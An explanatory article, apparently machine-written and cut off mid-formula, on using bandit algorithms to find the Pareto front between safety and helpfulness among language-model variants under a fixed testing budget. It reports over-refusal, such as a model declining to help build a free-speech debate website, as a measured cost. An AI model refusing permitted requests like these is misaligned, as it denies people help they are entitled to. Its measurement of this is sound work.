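# Adaptive search for the safety-helpfulness Pareto front among model variants under a fixed evaluation budget

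## What is being searched for, and what does one evaluation tell us?

A developer about to release a language model usually has many candidate versions, some more cautious and some more useful to the people who consult them. Tests can show which versions are worth having, but they take money and time, and no developer can test every version thoroughly. In adaptive search, the developer has a limited number of tests and uses the results so far to choose which version to test next. Most of the theory comes from work on "multi-armed bandits", a branch of statistics and machine learning about choosing among options of unknown value when the only way to learn about an option is to try it.

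### Variants and their two scores

A *variant* is one complete configuration of a model. A developer can make variants by fine-tuning (training the model further on selected examples), by merging (averaging the weights of two trained models), by rewriting the system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation), or by changing how readily a separate filter blocks requests. Small changes like these can have large effects. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. An early variant, with the outer biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

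The number of variants also grows quickly. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) fine-tuned four models with five training sequences, two limits on how far the model could drift from its starting point, two adapter sizes, two grading models and three random seeds. Plaut ran 72 test tasks for each of the resulting 480 combinations.

Testers usually measure safety with harmful requests and helpfulness with harmless ones. They need both because a model that refused everything would rank first on safety alone, as *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) points out. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses a second language model as a judge to label each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, and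 the *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless prompts that get a refusal. In one example of over-refusal from the paper, Llama-3-8B declined to help set up a website for debate about freedom of speech.

Subtracting each rate from 1 gives a score where higher is better. Helpfulness can also mean more than not refusing. Plaut's graders rated how fully the model did what the user asked on a scale from 0 to 3, and a variant that answers every harmless question badly would score poorly on such a scale.

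It is hard to score well on both safety and helpfulness because harmful and harmless requests can look alike. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a celebration or building a bomb. An instruction that makes a model more cautious will stop some people building bombs but also turn away some planning celebrations.

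Anthropic tested the same Claude Fable 5.1 weights with and without the system prompt that it uses on its consumer site (*System Card*, 2026). Without the prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. With the prompt, it gave harmless responses to 99.53% of harmful requests but refused 0.34% of the benign ones. Most developers would gladly accept that trade-off, but neither variant is better on both measures.

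### Dominance and the Pareto front

If one model variant is both safer and more helpful than another, it dominates the other, and nobody who cares about those two scores has a reason to prefer the dominated variant. If it is safer but less helpful, neither variant dominates, and the choice depends on what the model is for.

Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2024), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification*, distinguish three strengths of dominance. Variant j *weakly* dominates variant i if j's true mean is at least as high on every score. It dominates i in the *ordinary* sense if, in addition, it is higher on at least one. It *strictly* dominates i if it is higher on every score. They build the Pareto set, or *Pareto front*, on the strict version, and from here on "dominates" means strict dominance. In symbols, with θᵢ for the list of variant i's true means and θᵢᵈ for its mean on score d, the front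 is

S* = { i : there is no j with θⱼᵈ > θᵢᵈ for every score d }.

Under the strict convention, a model can stay on the front if it ties with a better model on either safety or helpfulness. In Anthropic's child-safety results, again without a system prompt, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both gave harmless responses to 100% of the harmful requests, while Opus 5 refused 0.15% of the benign ones and Fable 5 refused none. If those figures were the true means, Fable 5 would dominate Opus 5 in the ordinary sense but not in the strict one, so Opus 5 would stay on the front.

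Exact ties also cause a statistical problem. No finite number of tests can tell a tie from a minute difference, and a minute difference may decide whether a variant is on the front. *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that such ties do not occur, since otherwise finding the exact front is not a well-posed problem.

The six invented variants below are a running example. Each score is a variant's true long-run success rate, which the developer does not know.

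| Variant | True safety | True helpfulness | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.60 | on the front |
| B | 0.92 | 0.72 | on the front |
| C | 0.84 | 0.80 | on the front |
| D | 0.70 | 0.86 | on the front |
| E | 0.80 | 0.66 | off it: B and C dominate E |
| F | 0.60 | 0.50 | off it: all five others dominate F |

Each step from A to D gives up some safety and gains some helpfulness. B is better than E by 0.12 on safety and 0.06 on helpfulness, so nobody should choose E, even though it looks like a reasonable compromise.

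Choosing a single winner requires an exchange rate between safety and helpfulness, but finding the whole front does not. Artificial Analysis sets its exchange rate in advance, using a weighted mean in which refusals of harmful requests count for more than answers to harmless ones. If a developer here ranks the variants by w × safety + (1 − w) × helpfulness, A wins if w is above 0.75, B if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, C between 0.3 and 0.5, and D below 0.3. E and F never win. A developer who knows the front can choose w later, or can use the same tests to pick a variant for a children's tutoring site and another for a security firm. Other developers will prefer to set a safety floor, a minimum score that a variant must reach. *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025) covers that version of the problem.

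The Pareto front depends on which variants are compared. Al Hasan and Biswas report over-refusal and harmful compliance rates for five models on OR-Bench, a collection of prompts for measuring over-refusal. Llama-3-8B (11.12% over-refusal, 0.30% harmful compliance) is not on the front because Qwen-2.5-7B (0.80% and 0.16%) and Falcon-3-7B (9.47% and 0.00%) each beat it on both rates. It would be on the front only if both were removed. Adding variants trained with a better method can also push old ones off the front. OpenAI reports that its "safe-completion" training, which rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits, improved both safety and helpfulness scores compared with training a model to refuse.

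### The search as a bandit problem

The name "bandit" comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by pulling its arm. In this search, each variant is an arm and each *evaluation*, meaning one test run of one variant, is a pull. Each pull returns a list of scores, one for each objective.

Xue and colleagues set up language model testing this way. Each arm is a combination of a model, a prompt and decoding settings, which control how the model picks its next word. One evaluation runs one combination on one test item and returns a list of numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers vary from run to run around unknown means.

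At each step, the tester picks one of K variants and observes a noisy score for it. At the end, the tester names a set of variants, Ŝ, as the best guess at the true front S*. A method is *adaptive* if earlier results influence later picks. The simple alternative is *uniform allocation*, which tests every variant equally often.

Bandit researchers distinguish two aims. In *regret minimisation*, every pull of a poor arm counts as a loss. This fits a company that tries out variants on live customers, where each bad choice gives somebody a worse answer. In *pure exploration*, only the final guess counts, so the tester can pull poor arms freely if they yield information. A developer who tests variants in-house before release is mostly in the second position, because a harmful answer that only a grading program reads does little damage.

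Pure exploration comes in two settings. With *fixed confidence*, the tester chooses an acceptable risk of error, δ, and continues until the chance that Ŝ differs from S* is below δ, aiming to stop as early as possible on average. With a *fixed budget*, the tester has T evaluations (or a sum of money, B) and tries to minimize the chance of error when the budget runs out. The usual measure of error in both settings is all or nothing, so a guess that leaves out one front variant counts as just as wrong as a guess that gets all six variants wrong.

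Kone and colleagues argue that a fixed budget is often more practical than a fixed confidence level, citing clinical trials, where the number of patients is typically set beforehand and a fixed-confidence trial might run far too long. Safety testing before a release looks similar, because a tester with a short deadline cannot promise to continue until the answer is certain. SecureBio, for example, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, received updated configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13.

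### What fifty evaluations can and cannot show

In the running example, one evaluation consists of one harmful request and one harmless request, both drawn at random from large pools. A judge gives the first response a 1 if it is safe and the second a 1 if it answers the question well. Otherwise, the response gets a 0. One evaluation of variant A might return (1, 0).

One such result gives very little information about how safe a variant is. A, the safest variant, produces a safe response only 1.6 times as often as F, the least safe (0.96 against 0.60). An unsafe response is more informative, since F produces one ten times as often as A (0.40 against 0.04), but it takes 25 evaluations of A, on average, to see one.

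An average of several scores is more reliable than a single score, but working out how much more reliable requires an assumption about the noise. The usual one is that scores are *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ, which means that E[exp(u(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(u²σ²/2) for every number u. Extreme results are then about as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any score between 0 and 1, including a pass-or-fail mark recorded as 0 or 1, meets this condition with σ no larger than 1/2.

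The *standard error*, the typical distance between an average of n independent scores and the true mean, is then at most σ/√n. For scores between 0 and 1, it is at most 0.071 after 50 evaluations, 0.035 after 200 and 0.018 after 800, so halving the error takes four times as many evaluations. For pass-or-fail marks with true rate p, the exact formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is smaller when p is close to 1. After 50 evaluations, the standard error is 0.028 for A's safety and 0.069 for A's helpfulness.

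Suppose the developer gives each variant 50 evaluations, 300 in all, and gets the results below. The results are made up, but their errors are not unusually large, since every average lies within one standard error of its true value.

| Variant | True means (safety, helpfulness) | Averages over 50 evaluations | Appears to be on the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.96, 0.60) | (0.96, 0.62) | yes |
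| B | (0.92, 0.72) | (0.90, 0.68) | yes |
| C | (0.84, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.78) | yes |
| D | (0.70, 0.86) | (0.70, 0.84) | yes |
| E | (0.80, 0.66) | (0.84, 0.70) | yes, wrongly |
| F | (0.60, 0.50) | (0.58, 0.52) | no |

E was a little lucky, and B and C were a little unlucky, so E now seems more helpful than B and safer than C, and neither appears to dominate it. By a normal approximation, B and C will both fail to dominate E in roughly one in six batches of this size. A variant that is on the front can also look dominated. A is on the front only because it is 0.04 safer than B, and in about one in eight batches B will score higher than A on both measures and appear to dominate it.

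Published results have margins of error this large when each test is slow or expensive. Anthropic reports an appropriate-response rate of 60%, plus or minus 14 points, for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. That range includes the scores of all four other Claude models in the comparison.

More evaluations reduce random error but not systematic error. If the judge is too lenient, for example, the averages will converge to the wrong value. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges and found that they agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance, so judge error is a greater concern for the safety score.

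The variants also differ in how many evaluations they need, which depends on their *gaps*, roughly the margins by which they are on or off the front. If we treat two standard errors as a rough threshold for a clear difference, about 26 evaluations each of C and F are enough to show that C beats F on both scores. Showing the same for B and E takes about 470 each, because their helpfulness differs by only 0.06. A developer who gives all six variants 470 evaluations will therefore use about 440 of them on F after it is clearly off the front.

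## How does an elimination algorithm find the front within a fixed budget?

An elimination algorithm tests variants in rounds. After each round, it makes a final decision about the clearest variants and stops testing them. It therefore spends fewer evaluations than uniform allocation on clear cases like F, which leaves more of the budget for unclear ones. Researchers first worked this out for a single score, and most of the ideas already appear in that simpler problem.

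### Finding the best variant on one score

Suppose the developer wants only the most helpful variant, which is D in the running example. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) proposed an algorithm for this problem called Successive Rejects. With K variants, it runs K − 1 rounds. In each round, it tests the remaining variants equally often and drops the one with the lowest average helpfulness. It returns the last variant left.

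By the end of round k, each remaining variant has had

n_k = (T − K) / (L × (K + 1 − k)) evaluations, rounded up,

where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. The term K + 1 − k is the number of variants tested in round k, so each variant's share grows as the field shrinks, and L keeps the total within T. For six variants and T = 3,000, L is 1.95 and the cumulative numbers are 256, 308, 384, 512 and 768. The first variant to go has used 256 evaluations and the last two have used 768 each, making 2,996 in all. Uniform allocation would give each variant 500.

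Early rounds can be short because they are unlikely to eliminate the best variant. After k − 1 variants have been dropped, at least one of the k worst must remain. The algorithm can drop the best variant in round k only if its average score is no higher than that of one of these poor variants. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random error in averages, limits the chance that a better variant's average is no higher than a worse one's to exp(−nΔ²), where n is the number of evaluations each has had and Δ is the difference between their true means. The chance that D falls behind F in round 1 is therefore at most exp(−256 × 0.36²), less than one in a hundred trillion. The chance that D falls behind C in the last round is at most exp(−768 × 0.06²), or about 6%.

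In this single-score problem, a variant's gap Δᵢ is its distance below the best variant, and the best variant's gap is its lead over the runner-up. Audibert and colleagues summarize the gaps in two measures of difficulty:

H = 1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂² + … + 1/Δ_K²

H2 = the largest value of i/Δ₍ᵢ₎², where Δ₍₁₎ ≤ Δ₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ Δ₍K₎ are the gaps in increasing order.

H adds up the cost of settling every variant. H2 is never larger than H, and H is never larger than log(2K) × H2, so the two measures tell much the same story. For helpfulness in the running example, H is about 654 and H2 about 556. Audibert and colleagues prove that Successive Rejects picks the wrong variant with probability at most

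(K(K − 1)/2) × exp(−(T − K) / (L × H2)),

which falls to 5% at about 6,200 evaluations in the example. For uniform allocation, K/Δ₍₁₎² takes the place of H2, as if every variant were as hard to settle as the hardest one. That comes to 1,667 here. They also show that no algorithm can do much better in general. Even a tester who knows all the true success rates, but not which variant has which, will for some assignment of rates to variants have an error of order exp(−cT/H2), for a constant c, provided the rates are not too close to 0 or 1.

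Successive Rejects needs many rounds when there are many variants, such as 199 rounds for 200 variants. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) proposed Sequential Halving in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. It drops the worse half of the variants after each round, so it takes only 8 rounds for 200 variants, and it spends an equal part of the budget on each round. They prove that the number of evaluations it needs is within a doubly logarithmic factor (the logarithm of a logarithm) of the theoretical minimum.

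### Measuring the gaps when there are two scores

When safety counts too, a low average on one score is no longer a reason to drop a variant. A is on the front even though it is less helpful than every other variant except F. The algorithm can also now decide either that a variant is dominated or that it is on the front, and it needs to measure how clear each decision is.

Auer, Chiang and colleagues (2016), in *Pareto Front Identification from Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, supplied that measure for the fixed-confidence setting. It rests on two comparisons between variants i and j:

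m(i,j) = the smallest value of θⱼᵈ − θᵢᵈ over all scores d

M(i,j) = the largest value of θᵢᵈ − θⱼᵈ over all scores d.

If j dominates i, m(i,j) is positive and equals j's smallest lead over i on any score. If i is ahead of j on at least one score, M(i,j) is positive and equals i's largest lead over j. The two are the same number with opposite signs, but using both makes the formulas easier to read.

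For a dominated variant, the gap is the largest m(i,j) over all other variants j. B beats E by at least 0.06 on both scores and C beats E by at least 0.04, so E's gap is 0.06. Adding 0.06 to both of E's scores would be just enough to bring it up to the front.

For a variant on the front, more can go wrong. Another variant may come close to dominating it, or it may come close to dominating another front variant, and the algorithm also has to be careful about variants that it does dominate. Auer and colleagues' original formula refers to the true front, which the tester does not know. Kone and colleagues rewrote it without that reference:

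Δᵢ = the smallest value, over all j ≠ i, of min{ M(i,j), M(j,i)⁺ + (Δ*ⱼ)⁺ }.

Here x⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and Δ*ⱼ is the largest m(j,k) over all k ≠ j. If j is dominated, Δ*ⱼ is j's gap. If j is on the front, Δ*ⱼ is zero or negative, so (Δ*ⱼ)⁺ is 0.

A's gap is 0.04 and comes from its comparison with B. A's largest lead over B is M(A,B) = 0.04, on safety, and B's largest lead over A is M(B,A) = 0.12, on helpfulness. The gap is the smaller of the two, since no other variant gives A a smaller number. B's gap is also 0.04, because if B were a little more than 0.04 safer, it would dominate A.

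| Variant | Gap | What sets the gap | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | A is only 0.04 safer than B | 625 |
| B | 0.04 | B is 0.04 in safety short of dominating A | 625 |
| C | 0.06 | C is 0.06 in helpfulness short of dominating D, and it dominates E, whose gap is 0.06 | 278 |
| D | 0.06 | D is only 0.06 more helpful than C | 278 |
| E | 0.06 | B beats E by at least 0.06 on both scores | 278 |
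| F | 0.24 | C beats F by at least 0.24 on both scores | 17 |

The last column sums to H, about 2,101, which is three times the figure for finding the most helpful variant. H2 is about 1,389, which comes from the fifth-smallest gap (5/0.06²). A and B account for 60% of H and F for less than 1%, so a good method should test A and B often and F very little.

### Empirical Gap Elimination

The tester does not know the gaps either, but can estimate them by putting averages in place of true means. Kone and colleagues built a family of algorithms on this idea and called it Empirical Gap Elimination (EGE). Every round has the same four steps:

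1. Test each remaining variant a set number of times and update its averages, keeping all earlier scores.
2. Find the variants that appear to be on the front when compared only with the other remaining variants.
3. Compute every remaining variant's gap from the averages.
4. Remove the variants with the largest gaps. Declare a removed variant to be on the front if it appeared to be there in step 2, and dominated if it did not.

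If one variant is left at the end, it joins the declared front. The tester chooses how many variants to remove after each round and how often to test the rest. EGE-SR uses the numbers from Successive Rejects, and EGE-SH uses those from Sequential Halving. With a single score, EGE-SR is the same algorithm as Successive Rejects.

The next table shows EGE-SR applied to the running example with T = 3,000, assuming for simplicity that all averages equal the true means.

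| Round | Variants tested | Evaluations each so far | Largest gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 256 | 0.24 (F) | F is dominated |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 308 | 0.06 (C, D and E) | E is dominated |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 384 | 0.06 (C and D) | D is on the front |
| 4 | A, B, C | 512 | 0.08 (C) | C is on the front |
| 5 | A, B | 768 | 0.04 (A and B) | both are on the front |

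C's gap rises from 0.06 to 0.08 after D and E are removed, because the comparisons that made C hard to classify no longer matter. Round 1 uses more than half the budget (1,536 evaluations), since the algorithm has to evaluate every variant before it can drop any.

The order in which EGE removes variants affects whether it classifies them correctly. Suppose it removed B and C before E. Neither A nor D dominates E, because A is less helpful and D is less safe, so EGE would wrongly place E on the front. EGE must therefore remove a dominated variant before the variant that dominates it by the widest margin, which may be the only one that dominates it.

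If B appears to dominate E, then M(E,B)⁺ is zero, and the second part of the gap formula keeps B's gap from exceeding E's. The algorithm therefore cannot remove B before E unless their gaps are equal. In a tie, Kone and colleagues' rule keeps the variant that appears to be on the front and removes the one that appears dominated.

Ties like this are common because a front variant often takes its gap from a variant it dominates. With two variants left, a tie is certain. If B appears to dominate A by 0.01 in the last round, both have a gap of 0.01. The rule removes A as dominated and keeps B. If the algorithm removed B instead, it would declare B to be on the front, keep A as the last survivor and return both.

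The formula for estimated gaps in the paper's main text has a misprinted subscript, Δ*ᵢ where the proofs correctly use Δ*ⱼ. Code that followed the misprint would assign a gap of zero to every variant that appears to dominate another.

EGE-SH removes more variants early than EGE-SR does. With six variants and T = 3,000, it removes three variants after 166 evaluations each and one more after 499, and the last two get 999 each in total. The first three removed will be F and two of C, D and E, whose gaps are only 0.06. Under uniform allocation, each variant would get 500 evaluations before any decision.

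Some developers may want even fewer rounds, perhaps because human graders have to finish one batch before anyone can plan the next. Kone and colleagues adapt a schedule by Karpov and Zhang (2022) that works with any number of rounds. For 200 variants and two rounds, it uses half the budget to test all 200 equally and the other half to test the 14 that are hardest to settle. Judging by the error bounds, two rounds need about 3.5 times as many evaluations as the eight rounds of EGE-SH.

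### What the error bounds guarantee

Kone and colleagues prove upper bounds on the chance that EGE returns anything other than the exact front. In the table below, s is the number of variants on the front, q is the number of scores and σ is the noise level. The last column applies the bounds to the running example, where K = 6, s = 4, q = 2 and σ = 1/2.

| Method | Bound on the chance of error | Evaluations needed to bring the bound to 5% |
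|---|---|---|
| EGE-SR | 2(K − 1)² s q × exp(−(T − K) / (144σ² × L × H2)) | about 876,000 |
| EGE-SH | 2(K − 1)⌈log₂K⌉ s q × exp(−T / (288σ² × ⌈log₂K⌉ × H2)) | about 2,543,000 |
| Uniform allocation | 2(K − 1) s q × exp(−T / (144σ² × K/Δ₍₁₎²)) | about 996,000 |

Running 876,000 evaluations to compare six variants would be impractical, and it is unnecessary. By a normal approximation, uniform allocation gets this front wrong about 5% of the time with 1,900 evaluations and about 1% with 3,000. At T = 3,000, the EGE-SR bound on the probability of error is 388, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

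Most of the excess comes from the number 144. The proof shows that EGE makes no mistake as long as its estimates of the differences between front variants and all others are accurate to within a sixth of the relevant gap. Most runs don't need nearly that much accuracy, and requiring it multiplies the number of evaluations by 36, the square of six. The proof also adds up the chances of every estimation error in every round, although many of those errors would be harmless.

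The bounds are more useful for comparing methods as problems grow. The required budget is roughly proportional to L × H2 for EGE-SR and to K/Δ₍₁₎² for uniform allocation. In the running example these are 2,708 and 3,750. The difference is modest because F is the only easy variant. With 100 variants, two with gaps of 0.04 and 98 with gaps of 0.24, the figures would be about 8,140 and 62,500, so uniform allocation would need almost eight times as many evaluations. At least by this measure, elimination saves a developer many evaluations when the pool is large and most variants are poor, but few when there are only a handful of closely matched variants.

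If all the gaps are equal, uniform allocation has the best bound of the three. When Kone and colleagues tested such a case with 22 variants, uniform allocation did slightly better than EGE-SH, but EGE-SR did much better than both. The algorithm with the best bound therefore does not always perform best.

Could a cleverer algorithm do much better than EGE? Kone and colleagues show that on some problems it could not. Their lower bound covers problems with normally distributed noise in which the variants come in pairs, one on the front and one that only its partner dominates, with the pairs well separated. They take such a problem and change one variant's mean on one score by twice its gap. This changes the front but leaves H the same. With T evaluations, an algorithm cannot test every variant i more than T/(H × Δᵢ²) times, because those numbers add up to T. At least one variant must get that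 many evaluations or fewer, and for that variant the algorithm has trouble telling the original problem from the altered one. On at least one of these problems, its chance of error is at least

(1/4) × exp(−2T / (σ²H)).

The exponent has the same form as in the upper bounds, so on these problems the error of EGE falls as fast as possible, apart from constants and a factor of log K. The running example is outside this class because both B and C dominate E. For a problem in the class with the same H and σ = 1/2, the constants in the bounds differ greatly: the lower bound shows that an error below 5% requires at least about 420 evaluations, while the upper bounds guarantee it only after several hundred thousand.

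The result also covers only the worst case, so an algorithm might do better on other problems. Kone and colleagues cite a proof by Degenne (2023) that, even with a single score, no fixed-budget algorithm achieves the best possible rate on every problem, so the best method for a developer depends on the problem.

### Tests on vaccines and sorting networks

Kone and colleagues tested EGE on simulations built from real data. One used COV-BOOST, a clinical trial in which 2,883 people received a third dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. Each of the 20 arms was a combination of the first two doses and the third, and the three scores measured different parts of the immune response. Kone and colleagues simulated patients by drawing their responses from normal distributions with the published averages and spreads. The budget was 2,500 patients, or 125 per arm under uniform allocation. Two of the 20 combinations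 were on the front.

The other simulation used 206 designs for sorting networks, which are circuits that put items in order. A good design takes up little space on a chip and sorts many items per second. Measuring a design takes substantial resources, and repeated measurements differ slightly. The budget was 5,000 evaluations, an average of only about 24 per design. Five designs were on the front.

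Kone and colleagues ran every algorithm 4,000 times and counted how often it failed to return the exact front. EGE-SR and EGE-SH made far fewer errors than uniform allocation, in these two simulations and in four artificial problems with 10 to 200 arms. Neither version of EGE was clearly better. The advantage over uniform allocation was largest with many arms and complicated fronts, as the bounds suggest.

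These are good results for EGE, but none of the arms were language models, and the simulations matched EGE's assumptions. Every score had a stable mean and well-behaved noise, and no grader made systematic mistakes.

The experiments also included a rival method, APE-FB, which chooses a variant before every evaluation instead of working in rounds. It finds a variant that may well be on the front but is not yet certain to be, finds the variant that comes closest to dominating it, and evaluates whichever of the two has had fewer evaluations. Certainty is determined using a margin of (2/5)√(a/n) around the averages of a variant with n evaluations. With the best proven value of a, (25/36) × (T − K)/H, the bound for the running example reaches 5% at about 669,000 evaluations, fewer than for EGE-SR.

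The tester has to know H to set a, but H depends on the means that the tests are supposed to find. Kone and colleagues tried the ideal value and values ten times smaller and larger, and the results depended heavily on the choice. They also tried estimating H during testing, which failed badly. Audibert and colleagues had seen this danger in a similar single-score method. If the estimate of H is too high, the method explores too little. A good variant with a few unlucky early scores then gets no further tests, so its average never recovers. EGE avoids this because it needs only K and T.

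### Testing without a fixed budget

EGE plans all its rounds around T, which a developer may not know in advance. A release date can move, or a grader can turn out to be cheaper than expected. If the money runs out halfway, some variants will still be unsettled, and if money is left over, EGE has no rule for spending it.

*Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Saerens, Silue and colleagues, 2026) proposes Top-Two Pareto Front Thompson Sampling, a method that can stop after any evaluation. For each variant, it keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the variant's true scores given the results so far. Before each evaluation, it draws one pair of scores for every variant from these posteriors and finds the front among the drawn scores. It then removes the variants on that front and finds a second front among the rest. With probability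 ρ it tests a random variant from the first front, and otherwise a random variant from the second. At any point, its answer is the front of the posterior means.

In the running example, E would usually be on the second front, just behind B and C, and would get many tests. F would be on neither front once its scores were reasonably clear, and would get very few. The algorithm never permanently removes a variant, so one whose early scores are low by chance can still get more tests later.

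Saerens and colleagues compared the method with two versions of EGE (EGE-SH and EGE-SR), uniform allocation and a version of APE on eight artificial problems designed by Kone and colleagues. They set each problem's budget to its H and ran each method 100 times. Their main measure was the number of variants in both the true front and the returned set, divided by the number in at least one of them, so a nearly correct answer got partial credit. The new method beat uniform allocation and EGE-SH on all eight problems and was about as good as EGE-SR and APE. It was clearly better than both versions of EGE on the problem with 200 variants, but slower than EGE to find the exact front on a problem with ten scores. Setting ρ anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 worked well.

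In the same comparison, EGE's success rate went up and down as the budget changed, so a slightly larger budget sometimes gave worse results. The Bayesian method's success rate rose more smoothly.

The Bayesian method has a much weaker theoretical guarantee. When at least one of three or more variants is dominated, Saerens and colleagues prove only that the chance of error is at most (K + 3/2) × T^(−β) once T is large enough. The exponent β is no larger than 1/(8(K − 1)), which is 1/40 for six variants, so the bound falls to 5% only after more than 10⁸⁷ evaluations. They also prove exponential bounds for cases where there are only two variants or every variant is on the front. Their proofs assume that the tester knows the noise level, but the version used in the experiments had to estimate it.

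A developer who can stop at any time also needs a way to decide when to stop. Saerens and colleagues suggest measuring how much the posteriors of variants on the first front overlap with those of variants on the second. They average the overlap across all such pairs to get a value from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). On six of the eight problems, the answer reliably improved as the overlap fell. The measure was a poor guide on a problem with a single best arm and another that was almost as good. When the second-best arm wrongly appeared to be on the front, its overlap with the distant arms on the second front was small, so the measure was low even though the answer was wrong. Safety testers could easily face the same situation with two nearly identical fine-tunes, so a low overlap is not enough reason to stop.

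Saerens and colleagues also used the method to search 94 million chemical compounds for the best trade-offs between similarity to a target molecule and LogP, a property that affects how well a drug passes through membranes. An exhaustive search had found 52 compounds on the front. After about 30,000 evaluations, the method's answer scored above 0.8 for overlap with the true front, on the same measure as before. MolPAL, an established machine learning method, reached 0.28 at best, and random search found none of the 52.

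The method evaluated at most 50,000 of the 94 million compounds, so it could not have done this by testing each compound individually. Each compound consisted of three parts, chosen from lists of 376, 500 and 500, and a separate copy of the algorithm learned which parts worked well in each position. One evaluation therefore gave information about many compounds that shared a part. Basic EGE, however, does not use one variant's results to estimate another's, even if the two differ only in one line of the system prompt.

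## How do linear-bandit results reduce the evaluations needed?

A linear bandit algorithm can use one variant's results to estimate another's scores. It assumes that a few known settings determine the scores in the same way for every variant, so each result improves its estimates for all variants. When there are hundreds of variants but few settings, this can greatly reduce the number of evaluations needed.

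### Scores as weighted sums of settings

Suppose a developer varies the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data, the strictness of the system prompt, and how readily a filter blocks requests. Each setting runs from 0 (least cautious) to 1 (most cautious). Five data shares, five prompts and eight filter thresholds make 200 variants.

The *linear model* assumes that each true score is a weighted sum of a variant's features, with the same weights for all variants:

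θᵢᵈ = w₁ᵈ xᵢ₁ + w₂ᵈ xᵢ₂ + … + w_hᵈ xᵢ_h.

The h features of variant i, written xᵢ₁ to xᵢ_h, are known, and the weights for score d are not. Here h is 4, because the model needs a constant feature, equal to 1 for every variant, as well as the three settings. The true scores might be:

safety = 0.60 + 0.14 × data + 0.12 × prompt + 0.10 × filter

helpfulness = 0.90 − 0.04 × data − 0.16 × prompt − 0.10 × filter

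The developer now has to estimate 8 weights instead of 400 true scores. In this invented case, adding safety data makes the model safer with the least loss of helpfulness. A variant with the strictest prompt, the least safety data and the lowest filter setting scores 0.72 on safety and 0.74 on helpfulness. A variant with the least strict prompt, the most safety data and the same filter setting does better on both, scoring 0.74 and 0.86. Of the 200 variants, 35 are on the Pareto front, and 31 of those use the most safety data.

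Real scores will follow such a formula only approximately, but the theorems below assume that it holds exactly.

### Choosing which variants to test

The usual way to estimate the weights is *least squares*, which picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed scores. How accurate the predictions are depends on which variants the developer tests. If a share pᵢ of N evaluations goes to variant i, and V is the matrix Σ pᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, the variance of the predicted score for variant i is at most

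(σ²/N) × xᵢᵀV⁻¹xᵢ.

A *G-optimal design* is the set of shares that makes the largest of these variances as small as possible. The average of xᵢᵀV⁻¹xᵢ over the evaluations is always h, because Σ pᵢxᵢᵀV⁻¹xᵢ is the trace of V⁻¹V, the h × h identity matrix. The largest value cannot be below the average, so no design can make the largest variance smaller than hσ²/N. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the best design achieves this value. Yang and Tan (2021), in *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, quote a form of the theorem in which the design needs at most h(h + 1)/2 different variants, which is 10 when h is 4.

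In the developer's case, four variants are enough. One has all three settings at 1, and the other three each have a different setting at 1 and the rest at 0. With 2,000 evaluations, each variant gets 500, so the standard error of its average is 0.5/√500, or about 0.022.

The developer can then predict the other 196 variants without testing them. For example, to predict a variant with data and prompt at 1 and filter at 0, the developer adds the averages for the all-ones, data-only and prompt-only variants, subtracts the filter-only average and halves the result. With the true safety scores, this gives (0.96 + 0.74 + 0.72 − 0.70)/2 = 0.86, which matches the variant's true score. The prediction's standard error is again 0.022, and smaller for variants with intermediate settings.

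If the developer tested all 200 variants separately, each would get 10 evaluations and have a standard error of 0.158. Reducing the standard error to 0.022 would take 100,000 evaluations in total, 50 times the budget of 2,000. In general, the saving is a factor of K/h.

Most of this saving comes from the linear model and little from the design. If the developer gave all 200 variants 10 evaluations each and fitted the weights by least squares, the largest standard error would be about 0.030. This might be the wiser choice, because the developer could check whether the formula fits the results. The developer cannot check this with results from only four variants, because four weights can always match four averages exactly.

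### Finding the best variant on one score

Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, point out that in a linear problem it may be worth continuing to test a variant that is clearly not the best, because it can still provide information about the weights. In an ordinary bandit problem, there is no reason to keep testing such a variant.

Suppose two variants differ only by one step in filter threshold, which changes helpfulness by 0.014. If the developer tests only these two, making the difference as large as two standard errors takes about 19,600 evaluations. Testing the lowest and highest thresholds instead makes the difference seven times as large, so 400 evaluations are enough. This works even if the developer would never release either extreme.

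Soare and colleagues studied the fixed-confidence setting. They measure difficulty by comparing the uncertainty about each variant's distance from the best one with the distance itself:

H_LB = the smallest value, over all designs, of the largest (x* − xᵢ)ᵀV⁻¹(x* − xᵢ)/Δᵢ²,

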